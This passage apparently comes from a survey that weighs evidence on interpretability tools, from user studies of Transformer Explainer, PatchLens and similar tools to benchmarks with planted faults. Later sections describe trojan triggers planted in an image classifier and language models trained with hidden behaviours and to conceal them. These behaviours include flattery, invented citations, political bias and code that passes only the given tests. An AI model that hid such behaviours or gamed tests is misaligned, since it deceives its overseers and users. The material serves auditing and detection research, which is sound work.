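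The researchers then checked the hypotheses on a new sample of photographs. They used software to rank the photographs by how well they matched each description, and confirmed up to 40 matches by eye. They compared the network's accuracy on these with its accuracy on 100 typical photographs of the same object. A hypothesis counted as correct if accuracy on the matching photographs was lower by more than a set amount, such as 20 percentage points.

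People were more likely to form correct hypotheses from the algorithms' slices than from random errors. This is better evidence than most studies of exploration provide, because the baseline is realistic and the researchers checked the conclusions. But the algorithms only sometimes helped, and people often drew different conclusions from the same slice.

Participants also marked which of the 20 photographs they saw in a slice matched their description. The number of matches was not significantly associated with whether the hypothesis was correct. Earlier evaluations had often assumed that a slice was useful if most of its images matched one description.

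This assumption can fail. Suppose that a network misses 20 per cent of stop signs in any weather, and that 200 of 1,000 photographs show snow. It then misses 40 signs in snow. An algorithm could put 20 of those errors in one slice, and every participant would see snow in all 20 photographs. The slice would be coherent, but the hypothesis that snow causes errors would be false. To find this out, someone has to look at the snowy photographs in which the network found the sign. Susan should likewise compare the error rate on all the "What is" questions with the rate on the others.

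### Hypotheses from sparse autoencoders

Software can now propose hypotheses as well. *Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation* (Movva, Peng and colleagues, 2025) presents HypotheSAEs, a method that looks for features of a text that predict an outcome, such as whether people click on a headline. It trains a sparse autoencoder on *embeddings* (lists of numbers that summarise whole texts) and selects the autoencoder's features that best predict the outcome. A language model then describes how texts that activate each feature strongly differ from texts that activate it weakly. One resulting hypothesis is that headlines that mention being surprised or shocked get more clicks.

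A hypothesis can fail even if the feature predicts the outcome well, because the description may not fit the feature. Movva and colleagues prove a limit on this loss for outcomes between 0 and 1:

gap for the description ≥ gap for the feature − (1 − m) / s

The gap is the difference in average outcome between texts with and without the feature, or between texts with and without the described concept. The agreement m is the share of texts with the feature that contain the concept or the share of texts with the concept that activate the feature, whichever is lower. The last term, s, is the share of texts without the feature or the share without the concept, whichever is lower.

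Suppose a feature is active in 10 per cent of headlines, the described concept is equally common, and the feature has a gap of 0.20. If m is 0.9, the description must have a gap of at least 0.20 − 0.1/0.9, or about 0.09. If m is 0.8, the formula does not guarantee a positive gap. The description could still predict clicks, but only a test on headlines can show whether it does.

The researchers ran that test on held-back texts. They generated 20 hypotheses each for headlines, restaurant reviews and US Congress speeches, and had a language model mark which held-back texts fitted each description. A hypothesis counted as significant only if it helped to predict the outcome alongside the other 19 and passed a threshold adjusted for 20 comparisons. If all 60 hypotheses were worthless, we would expect fewer than one to pass.

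They ran the same test on three other methods. BERTopic groups similar texts into topics, NLParam trains a network to predict the outcome and describes the network's units, and HypoGeniC uses a language model to propose hypotheses from examples.

| Method | Significant hypotheses out of 60 | Cost for the speeches | Time for the speeches |
|---|---|---|---|
| HypotheSAEs | 45 | $1.29 | 18 minutes |
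| NLParam | 24 | $69.92 | 905 minutes |
| BERTopic | 23 | $0.19 | 3 minutes |
| HypoGeniC | 20 | $11.02 | 575 minutes |

This is strong evidence that the autoencoder's features lead to more findings that hold up. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025) add in *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* that selecting directly from the embeddings, without an autoencoder, gives worse hypotheses. They argue that autoencoders are better suited to discovering unknown concepts than to acting on known ones, where results have often been disappointing.

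HypotheSAEs had a smaller lead over simple methods when the right answers were known. The researchers created an outcome that depended on whether a text belonged to one of five topics, then checked whether each method recovered the topics. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, HypotheSAEs scored 0.58 on Wikipedia articles and BERTopic scored 0.48. On bills in Congress, HypotheSAEs scored 0.67 and BERTopic scored 0.65.

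Movva and colleagues also compared their findings with earlier research on the speeches, which had listed 300 phrases typical of one party or the other. For this comparison they generated 100 hypotheses, of which 33 were significant, and 28 of those still predicted the speaker's party after accounting for the phrases. The other 67 were not significant, which shows how many plausible hypotheses can fail when someone tests them.

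A hypothesis that passes may still be misleading about causes. For example, a topic might predict a speaker's party only because one party spoke more often in debates about a particular policy. *Conditional Hypothesis Generation for LLM-Based Text Analysis with Researcher-Specified Covariates* (2026) extends the method so that researchers can account for such background factors when selecting features. *Interpretable Discovery from Unstructured Data* (2025) instead treats all the features as hypotheses and tests them together, rather than choosing features by how well they predict the outcome.

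The findings can also be useful without explaining anything. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses features to find signs of AI-written text and reports that these signs make strong classifiers.

People play almost no part in HypotheSAEs. Software selects the features, one language model describes them, and another marks the texts. The results show that the features contain discoveries, but they don't show whether a person browsing the same features in a visual tool would find them. Researchers could test this by giving some people the visual tool and others a plain list of texts with their outcomes, then testing both groups' hypotheses and the automatic ones on the held-back texts.

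## Do users of a whole tool learn more, or only feel that they do?

People who explore data with a tool often report patterns that turn out to be false. Users of network visualisation tools can be just as wrong about how well they understand the network, so it matters whether a study tested them or only asked what they had learned. Most of the evidence on whole tools comes from tools for beginners, who are easy to recruit and can be quizzed on basic facts about how networks work.

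### Sixteen satisfied students

CNN Explainer is a web page from 2020 that shows a small image network at work. Users click from an overview of the whole network down to the arithmetic behind a single number. Its makers tested it with 16 students, 14 of them postgraduates, over video calls. Each student heard a five-minute introduction to image networks and a three-minute tutorial on the tool, then explored freely while thinking aloud. In the final questionnaire, every statement received an average rating above 6 on a scale of 1 to 7, except the one about whether the tool was easy to understand.

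The makers concluded that the students had come to understand image networks better. That may be true, but nobody tested the students. Some of what they learned could also have come from the introduction, or from the researchers, who encouraged questions.

The sessions also show why a high rating for a feature is weak evidence that it teaches anything. The students rated the animations highest. One animation shows how the network applies a detector by sliding a small window over an image. Many students watched it closely but did not report understanding the operation until they had read the text beside it or opened the formula. The makers suspected that the animation helped indirectly, by letting students check an idea they had already formed, but wrote that they would need a controlled experiment to test this.

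Some makers draw stronger conclusions from weaker evidence. In *NeuralVis*, Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2019) gave ten master's students an hour to complete four tasks with their tool, such as describing a network's layers and picking out the features that decided its answer. All ten finished. The students marked some detectors as important and others as useless. Zhang and colleagues took this as proof that the tool had given them an intuition for which parts matter. But the study had no comparison group, and they do not report checking whether the students had marked the right detectors. They could easily have checked by switching detectors off, which their tool allows with a click.

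### What usability, workload and trust scores measure

Sharma and Rawassizadeh (2026) used more careful questionnaires in *NeuroViz*. Their tool animates the training of a small network, showing activations as green pulses travelling forwards and errors as red pulses travelling back. They asked 31 graduate students to try it and six other tools for five to seven minutes each, then rate all seven.

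The students filled in three kinds of questionnaire. The System Usability Scale has ten statements on topics such as how complex the software is and how confident the user felt with it. The answers give a score from 0 to 100, and anything above 68 counts as better than average. The workload questionnaire, adapted from one by NASA, covers mental demand, time pressure, effort and frustration. The trust questionnaire covers whether users felt they could rely on the tool, found it predictable and transparent, and were confident that its results were accurate.

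| Tool | Usability (0–100) | Workload (1–5, lower is better) | Trust (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeuroViz | 81.0 | 1.68 | 4.20 |
| TensorFlow Playground | 77.8 | 1.75 | 3.93 |
| LLM Visualization | 67.2 | 2.11 | 3.85 |
| Transformer Explainer | 66.9 | 2.15 | 3.89 |
| CNN Explainer | 65.5 | 2.27 | 3.94 |
| GAN Lab | 64.9 | 2.19 | 3.82 |
| Netron | 59.8 | 2.38 | 3.63 |

NeuroViz had the best average on usability, workload and trust, though its lead over TensorFlow Playground could easily be due to chance. The evidence for its other leads is stronger than Sharma and Rawassizadeh report, because they corrected for multiple comparisons twice. They multiplied each p-value by six, for the six other tools, and also divided the usual 5 per cent threshold by six. With a single correction, NeuroViz did significantly better than five of the six tools on both usability and workload, and better than Netron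 on trust.

None of these scores measures learning. Someone can find a tool easy, undemanding and trustworthy while misreading its pictures. Users who say they are confident in a tool's accuracy usually cannot check it, because they would need to have the right answers already. A low workload score may mean either that the tool explains things clearly or that the user did not have to think much.

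This comparison has further problems. The students had already studied neural networks, so the tools had less to teach them. The tools also have different purposes. Netron draws the structure of a finished network and does not train anything, so it was bound to do badly with students who wanted to watch training. Students had five to seven minutes with each tool, which favours simple tools. Sharma and Rawassizadeh collected the data on LLM Visualization and Transformer Explainer in a separate phase, so those scores may not be comparable with the rest.

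They also report that 19 of the 26 students who gave a clear answer said the tools had changed how transparent neural networks seemed to them. But the question was about all seven tools together, so this result is not evidence that NeuroViz in particular had this effect.

### Transformer Explainer, a blog and a video

A quiz can show whether people learned what they think they learned. *Transformer Explainer* (Cho, Kim and colleagues, 2024) presents a web page about the transformer, the type of network behind most chatbots. Users type a sentence and watch a small language model, GPT-2, turn it into probabilities for the next token. They can also move sliders that control how randomly the model picks from the likely tokens.

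In a study published in 2026, Cho and colleagues recruited people online who were interested in generative AI but knew little about it, and randomly assigned them to the tool, a well-known blog post or a popular video series. The researchers had cut material irrelevant to the study's topics from the post and the videos. Participants studied for up to 45 minutes, then took a closed-book quiz of seven multiple-choice questions. The analysis covers 90 people, 30 in each group.

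Users of the tool got 73 per cent of the questions right, about five out of seven, and did significantly better than both other groups (p = 0.021 for each comparison). The tests were one-sided, so they could detect only a difference in the tool's favour. Two-sided tests would have given p-values of about 0.04, still under the usual limit of 0.05.

People who had used the tool rated their own understanding higher than those who had read the blog, in line with the quiz results. But people who had watched the videos rated their understanding about as highly as the tool's users did, while scoring no better on the quiz than the blog's readers. Cho and colleagues suggest that a smooth narrative can give people the impression of understanding without helping them remember. One viewer rated their understanding 4 out of 5 but admitted they couldn't remember the details during the quiz. A study that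 used only ratings would have found little difference between the tool and the videos.

The main weakness is that the researchers excluded 38 of the 128 participants. They excluded anyone who spent less than five minutes on their material, rushed the quiz, or got more than one of three simple questions about the material wrong. This is sensible with paid online participants, some of whom click through without reading, but it can undo the benefit of random assignment. If more people gave up on the tool than on the videos, the tool group would have ended up with a larger share of persistent people, who might have done well with either. The three questions also differed between the groups, so one set may have been harder to pass.

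It is also hard to know which part of the tool helped. Users rated Transformer Explainer's 20-step written guide as its most helpful feature. They did relatively badly on the one topic without dedicated interactive elements, which Cho and colleagues take as a sign that interaction matters, but that topic may simply be harder. Giving another group the written guide with still pictures would show how much the interaction adds.

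### PatchLens against Transformer Explainer

A good interactive tool is harder to outperform than a blog post. Lincroft and colleagues compared PatchLens with Transformer Explainer itself. PatchLens lets beginners run two techniques that researchers use on large language models. One of these, the *logit lens*, shows which tokens the model's internal state is closest to at each layer, as if the model had to answer at that point. PatchLens displays these tokens in a grid, with a row for each prompt token and a column for each layer.

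The other technique, *activation patching*, copies an internal state from one run of the model into another. For example, a user enters two unfinished sentences, one about which city the Eiffel Tower is in and one about which city the Colosseum is in, then drags a cell from the first sentence's grid onto the second's. If the model then completes the Colosseum sentence with "Paris" instead of "Rome", the copied state carried enough information to change the answer.

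The researchers recruited people with no formal background in AI and randomly assigned them to a guided tutorial in PatchLens or to Transformer Explainer. The analysis covers 32 PatchLens users and 29 Transformer Explainer users. Afterwards, everyone answered 13 multiple-choice questions on topics such as how a chatbot produces a reply, what it can remember and why it states falsehoods.

| | PatchLens | Transformer Explainer |
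|---|---|---|
| Correct answers out of 13 | 7.44 | 8.66 |
| Self-rated understanding (1–5) | 3.45 | 3.30 |
| Mental demand (median, 0–10) | 7 | 8 |
| People who wrote a prompt from scratch | 21 of 32 | 1 of 29 |

PatchLens users scored 1.22 questions lower on average, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 2.78 lower to 0.34 higher. The study could reliably detect only differences of at least 2.20 questions. Detecting a difference of 1.22 would take about 100 people per group.

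The data are compatible with a lead for Transformer Explainer of 2.78 questions, or 21 percentage points, which would matter to any teacher, so the result does not show that the tools teach equally well. To show equivalence, researchers would need the whole interval to lie within a range too small to matter, such as one question either way, and this interval extends far beyond that.

The study also doesn't show that PatchLens fails to teach. Transformer Explainer had already done better than a blog and a video, so PatchLens could do a little worse than Transformer Explainer and still teach well. The study had no group without a tool. And because the questions had to cover topics that people could learn from either tool, none asked participants to predict what a patch would do, which is the skill that PatchLens offers and Transformer Explainer does not.

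The result still makes a PatchLens lead of more than about a third of a question unlikely, at least on these topics and after one session. It is also a reason to doubt that letting beginners intervene inside a model would greatly improve their general knowledge of chatbots.

### Was the comparison fair?

Lincroft and colleagues checked whether three features of their study could have distorted the comparison. One was the wording of the test. One question depended on Transformer Explainer's vocabulary. It describes a user who shows a chatbot three labelled film reviews before asking about a new one, and asks participants what changes inside the model. Three of the four answers, including the right one, mention the model's weights. PatchLens's tutorial teaches the idea through examples and never uses the word "weights". PatchLens users could therefore have understood that the model does not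 retrain on the three reviews, but failed to recognise the answer that says so.

The test could also have favoured PatchLens, because Lincroft and colleagues wrote it alongside the PatchLens tutorial. One part of the tutorial demonstrates that the model has access only to its prompt, and three of the test's 13 questions are about what text the model takes as input.

The groups also differed before they started. People assigned to Transformer Explainer were more interested in learning about AI, by 0.67 standard deviations. With groups of about 30, chance typically produces differences of about a quarter of a standard deviation, so this one is unusually large. More interested people may learn more from any tool. However, the PatchLens group used generative AI somewhat more often and had seen more about it in the media.

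Exclusions are the third possible source of distortion. The researchers removed six people, four of them from the PatchLens group, mostly because they had changed their answers about their background until they qualified.

| Analysis | Difference (PatchLens minus Transformer Explainer) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| All 13 questions | −1.22 | −2.78 to 0.34 |
| Without the question about weights | −0.91 | −2.36 to 0.54 |
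| Adjusted for differences at the start | −1.28 | −3.07 to 0.51 |
| With the six excluded people | −0.54 | −2.08 to 0.99 |

Transformer Explainer is ahead in every version of the analysis, but every interval includes zero, so no single choice by the researchers explains why the result is inconclusive. However, restoring six excluded people more than halves the estimated gap.

The lack of a pre-test is harder to fix. Both groups did better than the three or so correct answers expected from guessing, but 52 of the 61 participants used generative AI at least several times a week and may have already known some of the answers, so the study cannot show how much either group learned. Lincroft and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which scores on a language-model topic fell in every group, including one that had no tutorial, so improvement is not guaranteed.

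They left out a pre-test to save time and to avoid alerting participants to what the test would cover. These are reasonable concerns, but leaving it out lost a lot of precision. If scores before and after had a correlation of 0.7, adjusting for the earlier scores would have roughly halved the number of people needed for the same precision.

### Feelings and behaviour in the PatchLens study

The two groups rated their own understanding almost equally, with PatchLens users slightly higher despite their lower scores. They gave these ratings straight after the test, when they had just seen what they could and could not answer. The ratings alone give no hint that Transformer Explainer might have taught more, though the difference in scores is too uncertain to show that it did.

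The clearest advantage users reported for PatchLens was lower mental demand. Ten of its 32 users rated the demand below 7 out of 10, compared with two of 29 for Transformer Explainer. The comments suggest a reason, as PatchLens users complained more about the controls, while Transformer Explainer users complained more about jargon and missing background knowledge. PatchLens may have made the subject easier, or it may have required users to learn less of it.

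The prompts are better evidence than the comments because they show what users did. PatchLens users ran 211 different prompts of their own. Transformer Explainer users ran 27, and 26 of those only added words to the sentence already on the screen. Many PatchLens users took a type of question from the tutorial and changed the content. One user saw the model follow false patterns in arithmetic, then told it that cats are made up of small mice and asked what dogs are made up of.

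This shows that people will experiment with PatchLens, although the design of the two tools explains part of the gap. PatchLens shows nothing until the user runs a prompt, and its tutorial suggests that users try their own. Transformer Explainer opens with an example already filled in. A tool that gets people to experiment may teach them more over several weeks, but in this one-hour session the extra experiments produced no detectable gain in knowledge.

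The prompts also show that what some users praise is not a reliable guide to what others will do. In the study by Cho and colleagues, 26 of the 30 users of Transformer Explainer named interactivity as one of its most helpful features, and many singled out typing in their own text. When Lincroft and colleagues recorded what people did with the same tool, only one of 29 wrote a new sentence. These were different people with different instructions, so the comments in the earlier study may have been accurate.

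### More trust, same chatbots

Some tools are meant to change what people do, so researchers can look for that change directly. In *Neural Transparency*, Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn (2025) built an interface for people who design their own chatbots by writing instructions for a language model. The interface uses the model's activations to predict how empathetic, honest or toxic the chatbot will be, and shows the predictions in a circular chart.

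To make the predictions, the researchers had the model answer questions under opposite instructions, such as to be caring and to be detached. They averaged the activations for each kind of answer and subtracted one average from the other. The result is a direction, **b**, for empathy. If **a** is the list of activations at the end of the user's instructions, then

score = (**a** · **b**) / length of **b**

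With two activations, for example, **b** might be (3, 4), which has length 5, and **a** might be (2, 1). The score is then (2 × 3 + 1 × 4) / 5 = 2. A negative score would mean the chatbot leans towards detachment.

Eighty people designed a chatbot for emotional support and talked to it for up to ten minutes. About half saw the chart, and they gave it 5.98 out of 7 for helpfulness and 6.05 for wanting to see it again. But they wrote about as many versions of their instructions as the others, averaging 1.64 compared with 1.58. The two groups' final chatbots had similar scores on every trait, and the people who saw the chart felt no better able to predict unintended behaviour.

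The group with the chart did report more trust in their chatbots afterwards, 5.60 out of 7 compared with 5.13 in the other group, and Karny and colleagues conclude that the chart increased trust. The evidence is thin. That group already had slightly higher trust before seeing the chart, and the change in trust did not differ significantly between the groups. Of seven comparisons of final ratings or changes, only the one for final trust had a p-value below 0.05, at 0.042.

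More trust would also not necessarily be a benefit, because a good tool should raise people's trust in good chatbots and lower it in bad ones. Testing that would require chatbots that the researchers already know to be honest or dishonest. In this study, participants wrote their own chatbots, most of which were probably harmless.

Karny and colleagues argue that people need such a tool because participants' predictions differed significantly from the tool's scores on 11 of 15 traits. People expected their chatbots to be more honest and less sycophantic than the scores indicated. However, this argument relies on the scores being accurate. In tests with artificial instructions, the scores matched the intended level of empathy well but the intended level of hallucination poorly. Shorter instructions also tended to get more extreme scores than longer ones with the same meaning. When a person's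 prediction differed from the score, the person may sometimes have been right. Comparing both with what the chatbot then wrote would show which was more accurate.

The task may have been too easy for the chart to make a difference, because most attempts at a supportive chatbot would turn out reasonably well. Several participants also said that ten minutes was too short. One participant's experience suggests how the chart could help. The chart indicated that the chatbot would not prioritise honesty, although the participant had asked it to, and the chatbot then gave false information.

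### Experts who misread the display

Kaur, Nori and colleagues, in *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020), tested whether professionals judge their own understanding better than beginners do, using data scientists and two widely used tools. The tools draw charts of how much each input, such as age or education, contributed to a model's predictions. The models were not neural networks, and the data came from a table of people's incomes, so the results are only indirect evidence about neural-network displays.

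The researchers planted four faults in the data and watched 11 data scientists from a large technology company use one of the tools. For one fault, they replaced the ages of 10 per cent of the high earners with 38, the average age, so the chart showed a strange spike at that age. Four of the 11 people noticed something odd. Across all four faults, people noticed a problem in 11 of 44 cases, even though the researchers gave credit for any sign of suspicion or confusion.

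Yet these data scientists rated their confidence in understanding the charts at 5.6 out of 7. One looked at the spike and wrote, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it". Some assumed the tools were right because they were popular and publicly available.

In a survey of 197 people with experience of machine learning, Kaur and colleagues asked what the axes of the charts meant. No more than 6 per cent could accurately describe the score axis, whichever type of chart they saw, and about half did not understand it at all. The researchers had also swapped the labels for roughly half of the participants, so that the least important inputs appeared most important. These participants had less confidence in the model, but they were no less confident that the explanations were reasonable and no less willing to put the model into use.

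The study had no group without charts, so it does not show that the charts made anyone's judgement worse. People with only a table of numbers might have missed the same faults. The study does show that experienced users can be confident about a display they cannot read. Kaur (2024) cites several studies in which practitioners and members of the public likewise misused such tools or trusted them too much.

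### What opinions are good for

Opinions are not always misleading. In the survey by Kaur and colleagues, users of one tool read the charts more accurately than users of the other, and they were also more confident and found the work less demanding. Ratings and scores have pointed in the same direction in some comparisons but not in others:

| Comparison | What users felt | How they scored |
|---|---|---|
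| Transformer Explainer and a blog | Understood more with the tool | Better with the tool |
| Transformer Explainer and videos | Understood about the same | Better with the tool |
| PatchLens and Transformer Explainer | Understood about the same | Unclear, Transformer Explainer ahead |
| Two chart tools for data scientists | More confident with one | Better with the same one |

Individuals' ratings of their own understanding also partly predict their test scores. The correlation between the two was 0.44 for PatchLens and 0.52 for Transformer Explainer in the study by Lincroft and colleagues, and 0.49 among the data scientists. A correlation of 0.5 means the ratings account for about a quarter of the variation in scores. So within a group, the people who feel they understand more usually do, but everyone in the group could still be overconfident.

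Users' opinions are most useful for finding faults in a tool. Ten philosophy students tried an early version of PatchLens, and two lost confidence in it when a bug, which the makers later fixed, produced misleading results for prompts that ended with a space. The students' usability ratings averaged only 51.9, and Lincroft and colleagues sensibly used that score to look for problems rather than to measure the tool's quality. Before the quiz study, Cho and colleagues asked 145 people to compare Transformer Explainer with a blog post. Although 74 per cent preferred the tool, some did not know what to look at first. The makers added the written guide in response, and such complaints almost disappeared.

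Opinions probably also help to predict whether people will adopt a tool, since few people return to software they dislike. None of these studies followed users long enough to check, and someone who rates their wish to see a chart again at 6 out of 7 may never reopen it. Even if opinions did predict adoption, adoption would be weak evidence of learning. Transformer Explainer has had more than 490,000 users, but the videos it was compared with have had over 7.5 million views, and in the only direct comparison, people who watched the videos learned less than people who used the tool.

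Lower confidence can even be a sign of progress. Before building PatchLens, Lincroft and colleagues taught the logit lens to 13 philosophy students. The students who had been most confident at the start became less sure that they could explain how language models work, and one reported being more aware of their own confusion. Yet these students were making competent observations about the model. If the lesson had been judged only by a questionnaire about perceived understanding, it would have seemed to fail them.

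A better approach is to ask people how sure they are of each answer on a test. Researchers could then compare the number of confident wrong answers people give with the tool and with its baseline. A tool might raise the average score and still produce more confident mistakes, which is a serious drawback if its users decide whether a model is safe to use. Rating their confidence on each of 13 questions would take participants only a minute or two.

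## Can known answers and AI agents replace human users?

A user's explanation of why a particular network makes a strange mistake is harder to mark than a quiz about how chatbots work, because no textbook contains the answer. Researchers can create a known answer by planting the cause themselves, as Adebayo and colleagues did with hospital tags on X-rays and Kaur and colleagues did with wrong ages in a table of incomes. Others have turned planted faults into benchmarks to compare many tools on the same networks. Some newer benchmarks give the tool to an *AI agent* instead of a human user. An AI agent is a language model that can operate software and work through many steps by itself.

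### Triggers planted in an image classifier

In *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) planted 12 *trojans* in a ResNet-50. A trojan is a hidden rule that makes a network give a chosen wrong answer when a certain trigger appears in the image. Four of the triggers were small patches, such as a smiley emoji that led to the answer "bullfrog". Four were styles applied to the whole image, such as elephant skin, which led to "ice cream". The other four were everyday objects, so the network might classify a photograph containing a fork as a cicada.

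The researchers planted each trojan by altering or relabelling about one in 3,000 training images for a patch or style, or one in 1,500 for an object, and then training the network for two more passes. The patches and styles worked on 82 to 100 per cent of test images, but the objects worked on only 31 to 43 per cent.

All nine tools in the comparison produce pictures meant to show what pushes the network towards a given answer. Eight make synthetic pictures, and the ninth selects patches of natural images. Some of the synthetic pictures were feature visualisations, either of the output unit for the affected class or of inner units that strongly promote it. The researchers divided 1,000 people into ten groups. Nine groups each saw one tool's pictures, and the tenth saw those from all nine. For each trojan, people picked the trigger from eight options.

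Guessing would be right 12.5 per cent of the time. With 100 people in a group, the standard error of a guessed score is √(0.125 × 0.875 / 100), or 3.3 percentage points, so a score above about 19 per cent on one trojan is unlikely to be luck. The best tools beat guessing on average, but people using them found the right trigger no more than half the time. The group that saw all the visualisations did best, though not by a statistically significant margin. No tool reliably helped people find the styles.

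Pictures of inner units were less useful than pictures of the output unit. Casper and colleagues suggest that the network uses several units together to recognise a trigger, and that many of the units shown respond to unrelated things. This is a problem for tools that rely on users understanding a network one unit at a time.

The test was also easier than real debugging. People knew there was a trigger, the software was given the class it affected, and the right answer was on the list. A planted association also tends to be unusually strong. But a collection of ordinary photographs would not have revealed the emoji, so the study supports the argument that synthetic pictures can show what a dataset lacks. Casper and colleagues also tried 16 methods that highlight the influential parts of an image. Even on images that contained a patch, most struggled to locate it better than a simple edge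 detector did.

### AI agents that look for hidden behaviour

Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built *AuditBench*, a similar benchmark for language models. They trained 56 versions of the open model Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users, inventing citations about AI safety or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. Half learned their behaviour from example conversations and half from documents describing it. The researchers then trained every version not to disclose its behaviour when asked, using either a milder or a stricter method.

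The investigator was an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from Anthropic. It could chat with the target model and, in most conditions, use one extra tool. At the end it made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour, and a run counted as a success if another language model judged any of them correct. Each tool had 896 runs, 16 on each of the 56 targets.

Three of the tools change how the target produces text. *Text completion* has the target continue a raw document instead of replying in a chat, *user sampling* has it write the user's next message, and *prefilling* fixes the opening words of its reply. Sheshadri and colleagues also made a version of each tool in which a helper model writes many varied prompts and returns all the results.

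| Extra tool | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Text completion with a helper | 58.0% |
| User sampling with a helper | 53.2% |
| Prefilling with a helper | 51.6% |
| None (chat only) | 35.5% |
| The same three techniques without a helper | 34.5–35.0% |
| Summaries of test conversations from Petri, an automated auditing tool | 30.9% |
| Steering the target's activations towards honesty | 22.3% |

Internal tools, which read or change the target's activations, did worse than the best tools that only use its text. The five internal tools raised the average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent on targets that learned from documents and had the milder secrecy training, but lowered it by three or four points on targets with the stricter training. The sparse autoencoder (SAE), which gave the agent a list of labelled features, helped little on any type of target.

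These figures are less precise than 896 runs would suggest, because the runs covered only 14 behaviours. Doing 16 runs on one target is a bit like asking one participant the same question 16 times. A gap of 20 points is probably real, but a gap of two or three could disappear with a different set of behaviours.

### Why good evidence went unused

Sheshadri and colleagues found that a tool could produce real clues without improving the agent's success rate. They call this the tool-to-agent gap, and their records of the runs suggest several causes.

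Agents often didn't use the tool. In two thirds of the runs that offered text completion without a helper model, the agent never called the tool. Agents also used tools badly. With prefilling, for example, they often supplied opening words that the target would probably have produced anyway. The helper model fixed much of these problems by doing the work for them.

Other tools distracted the agent. Steering a target towards honesty often made it report faults that it did not have, and the agent then investigated those. In runs where the agent read the Petri summaries, it questioned the target only about a third as often as the chat-only agent, which had no extra tool. In half of those runs, it used its questions to test ideas from Petri. With the summaries, the agent missed some behaviours that the chat-only agent usually found.

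Sometimes the agent had the right clue but did not see what it meant. One target cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that passed only the given tests. The SAE showed features for the input format of competitive programming problems, but agents responded with general questions about puzzles and code.

The SAE had one clear success. One group of targets was sceptical of AI regulation, but only when discussing specific laws. On one such target, the chat-only agent discovered this in one of 16 runs, and the agent with the SAE did so in eight. Three other tools each led to success in 14 or 15 runs on the same target, a comparison that a case study of the SAE alone would have left out.

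A score on AuditBench therefore reflects the combined effect of the tool, how it presents its output and the agent's skill. Studies with people also measure this combination, with the user in place of the agent, which is a good reason to run them. A simpler check for relevant evidence in a tool's output would have overrated several of these tools.

### Predicting the effect of an edit

Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, ran models on real users' prompts instead of planting behaviours. Another model flagged surprising responses, and an agent edited the prompts to look for the cause. In one case, Google's Gemma 3 misdescribed the range of a function called randomNum in 26 of 30 responses. The function's inputs were named "max" and "min", although it did not use them as a maximum and minimum. When the agent renamed them "a" and "b", the error appeared in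 one of 30 responses.

Each experiment of this kind tests whether a particular edit changes how often the behaviour occurs, so it provides a question with a known answer. The researchers kept edits that shifted the rate by at least 50 percentage points as true cases and edits that shifted it by at most 15 as false ones. Marking the answers does not depend on a theory of why the behaviour occurs.

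A predictor agent then read the original conversation and the proposed edit, and estimated the probability that the edit would matter. In some conditions it could also make up to five calls to a tool that reads the model's activations. The three tools were an SAE, an *activation oracle* (a language model trained to answer questions about activations) and a *natural-language autoencoder* (which describes an activation in ordinary prose). The researchers scored predictors by AUROC, the chance that a predictor gives a random edit that mattered a higher probability than a random one that didn't, so guessing scores 0.5.

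| What the predictor had | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation only | 0.819 | 0.793 | 0.814 |
| Activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.784 | 0.810 |
| Natural-language autoencoder | 0.812 | 0.654 | 0.808 |
| SAE | 0.809 | 0.746 | 0.812 |

Across 1,294 cases, none of the tools improved the models' performance, and two made Gemini's considerably worse. With Opus, the researchers also varied the number of tool calls and the amount of output per call, but the best setting gained only 0.004.

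The natural-language autoencoder often led Opus to predict that an edit would make no difference. Opus's accuracy rose from 74 to 81 per cent on edits that had no effect, but fell from 73 to 63 per cent on edits that did. The autoencoder's descriptions usually mentioned both the part of the prompt that the edit changed and the resulting behaviour, but in a sample of 479 cases in which the edit mattered, they explicitly connected the two in only three.

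In one case, a user asked Gemma about streamers' goals on the video site Twitch, and Gemma looked up a channel called "xqc", a name it had copied from a default setting elsewhere in the prompt. The autoencoder's descriptions mentioned famous streamers, so the predictor concluded that Gemma had chosen a well-known name. It wrongly predicted that changing the default would have no effect. Without the tool, the predictor had noticed that the name appeared only in that setting and predicted correctly.

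The result covers only tools that read activations. The predictor could not alter the prompt or the activations, because that would have meant running the experiment it was supposed to predict. The researchers also did not test attribution graphs, which are meant to show the connections that these descriptions lack.

Supporters of such tools often say they are meant to suggest hypotheses, not to decide between them. Karvonen and colleagues examined four published cases in which a natural-language autoencoder had suggested the cause of a strange behaviour. They described each behaviour to two older Claude models without the tool's output, and the models' first three guesses included the published cause in at least 60 per cent of attempts. This result weakens the supporters' defence, but the researchers already knew the causes when they wrote the descriptions, which may have helped the models.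 Four cases are also too few to show how often a tool suggests something that nobody would have guessed.

### Are planted behaviours easier to find?

Karvonen and colleagues think their tools failed partly because natural behaviours leave different traces from planted ones. If researchers train a model to keep a secret word, the word may show up in the activations even though it isn't in the prompt, so an investigator can look for words that don't belong there. In the randomNum case, the activations might not have contained anything out of place, because the cause was an ordinary part of the prompt.

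This is plausible, but the two studies also differ in their tasks. In AuditBench, an agent has to discover an unknown behaviour, while Karvonen and colleagues describe the behaviour and ask what an edit would do to it. The tools might have failed at predicting the effects of edits to planted behaviours too.

In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) isolated the effect of training more carefully. They planted three harmless quirks in small language models: false beliefs about baking cakes, a preference for Italian food, and a habit of mentioning submarines in military discussions. They used seven training methods, adjusted so that, with few exceptions, models with the same quirk showed it about equally often. If a tool found a quirk more easily in one model than in another, it was therefore unlikely to be because that model showed the quirk more.

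With an activation oracle, an investigator identified the quirk 41.1 per cent of the time on average in the directly trained models, but only 16.3 per cent of the time in new models that picked up the quirk by training on those models' responses. Quirks were also hard to find when the researchers worked them into the model's original training data instead of adding them afterwards. Working them in this way is probably closer to how unwanted behaviour arises in practice. Mixing in unrelated text, another way to make planted behaviours more realistic, had no consistent effect.

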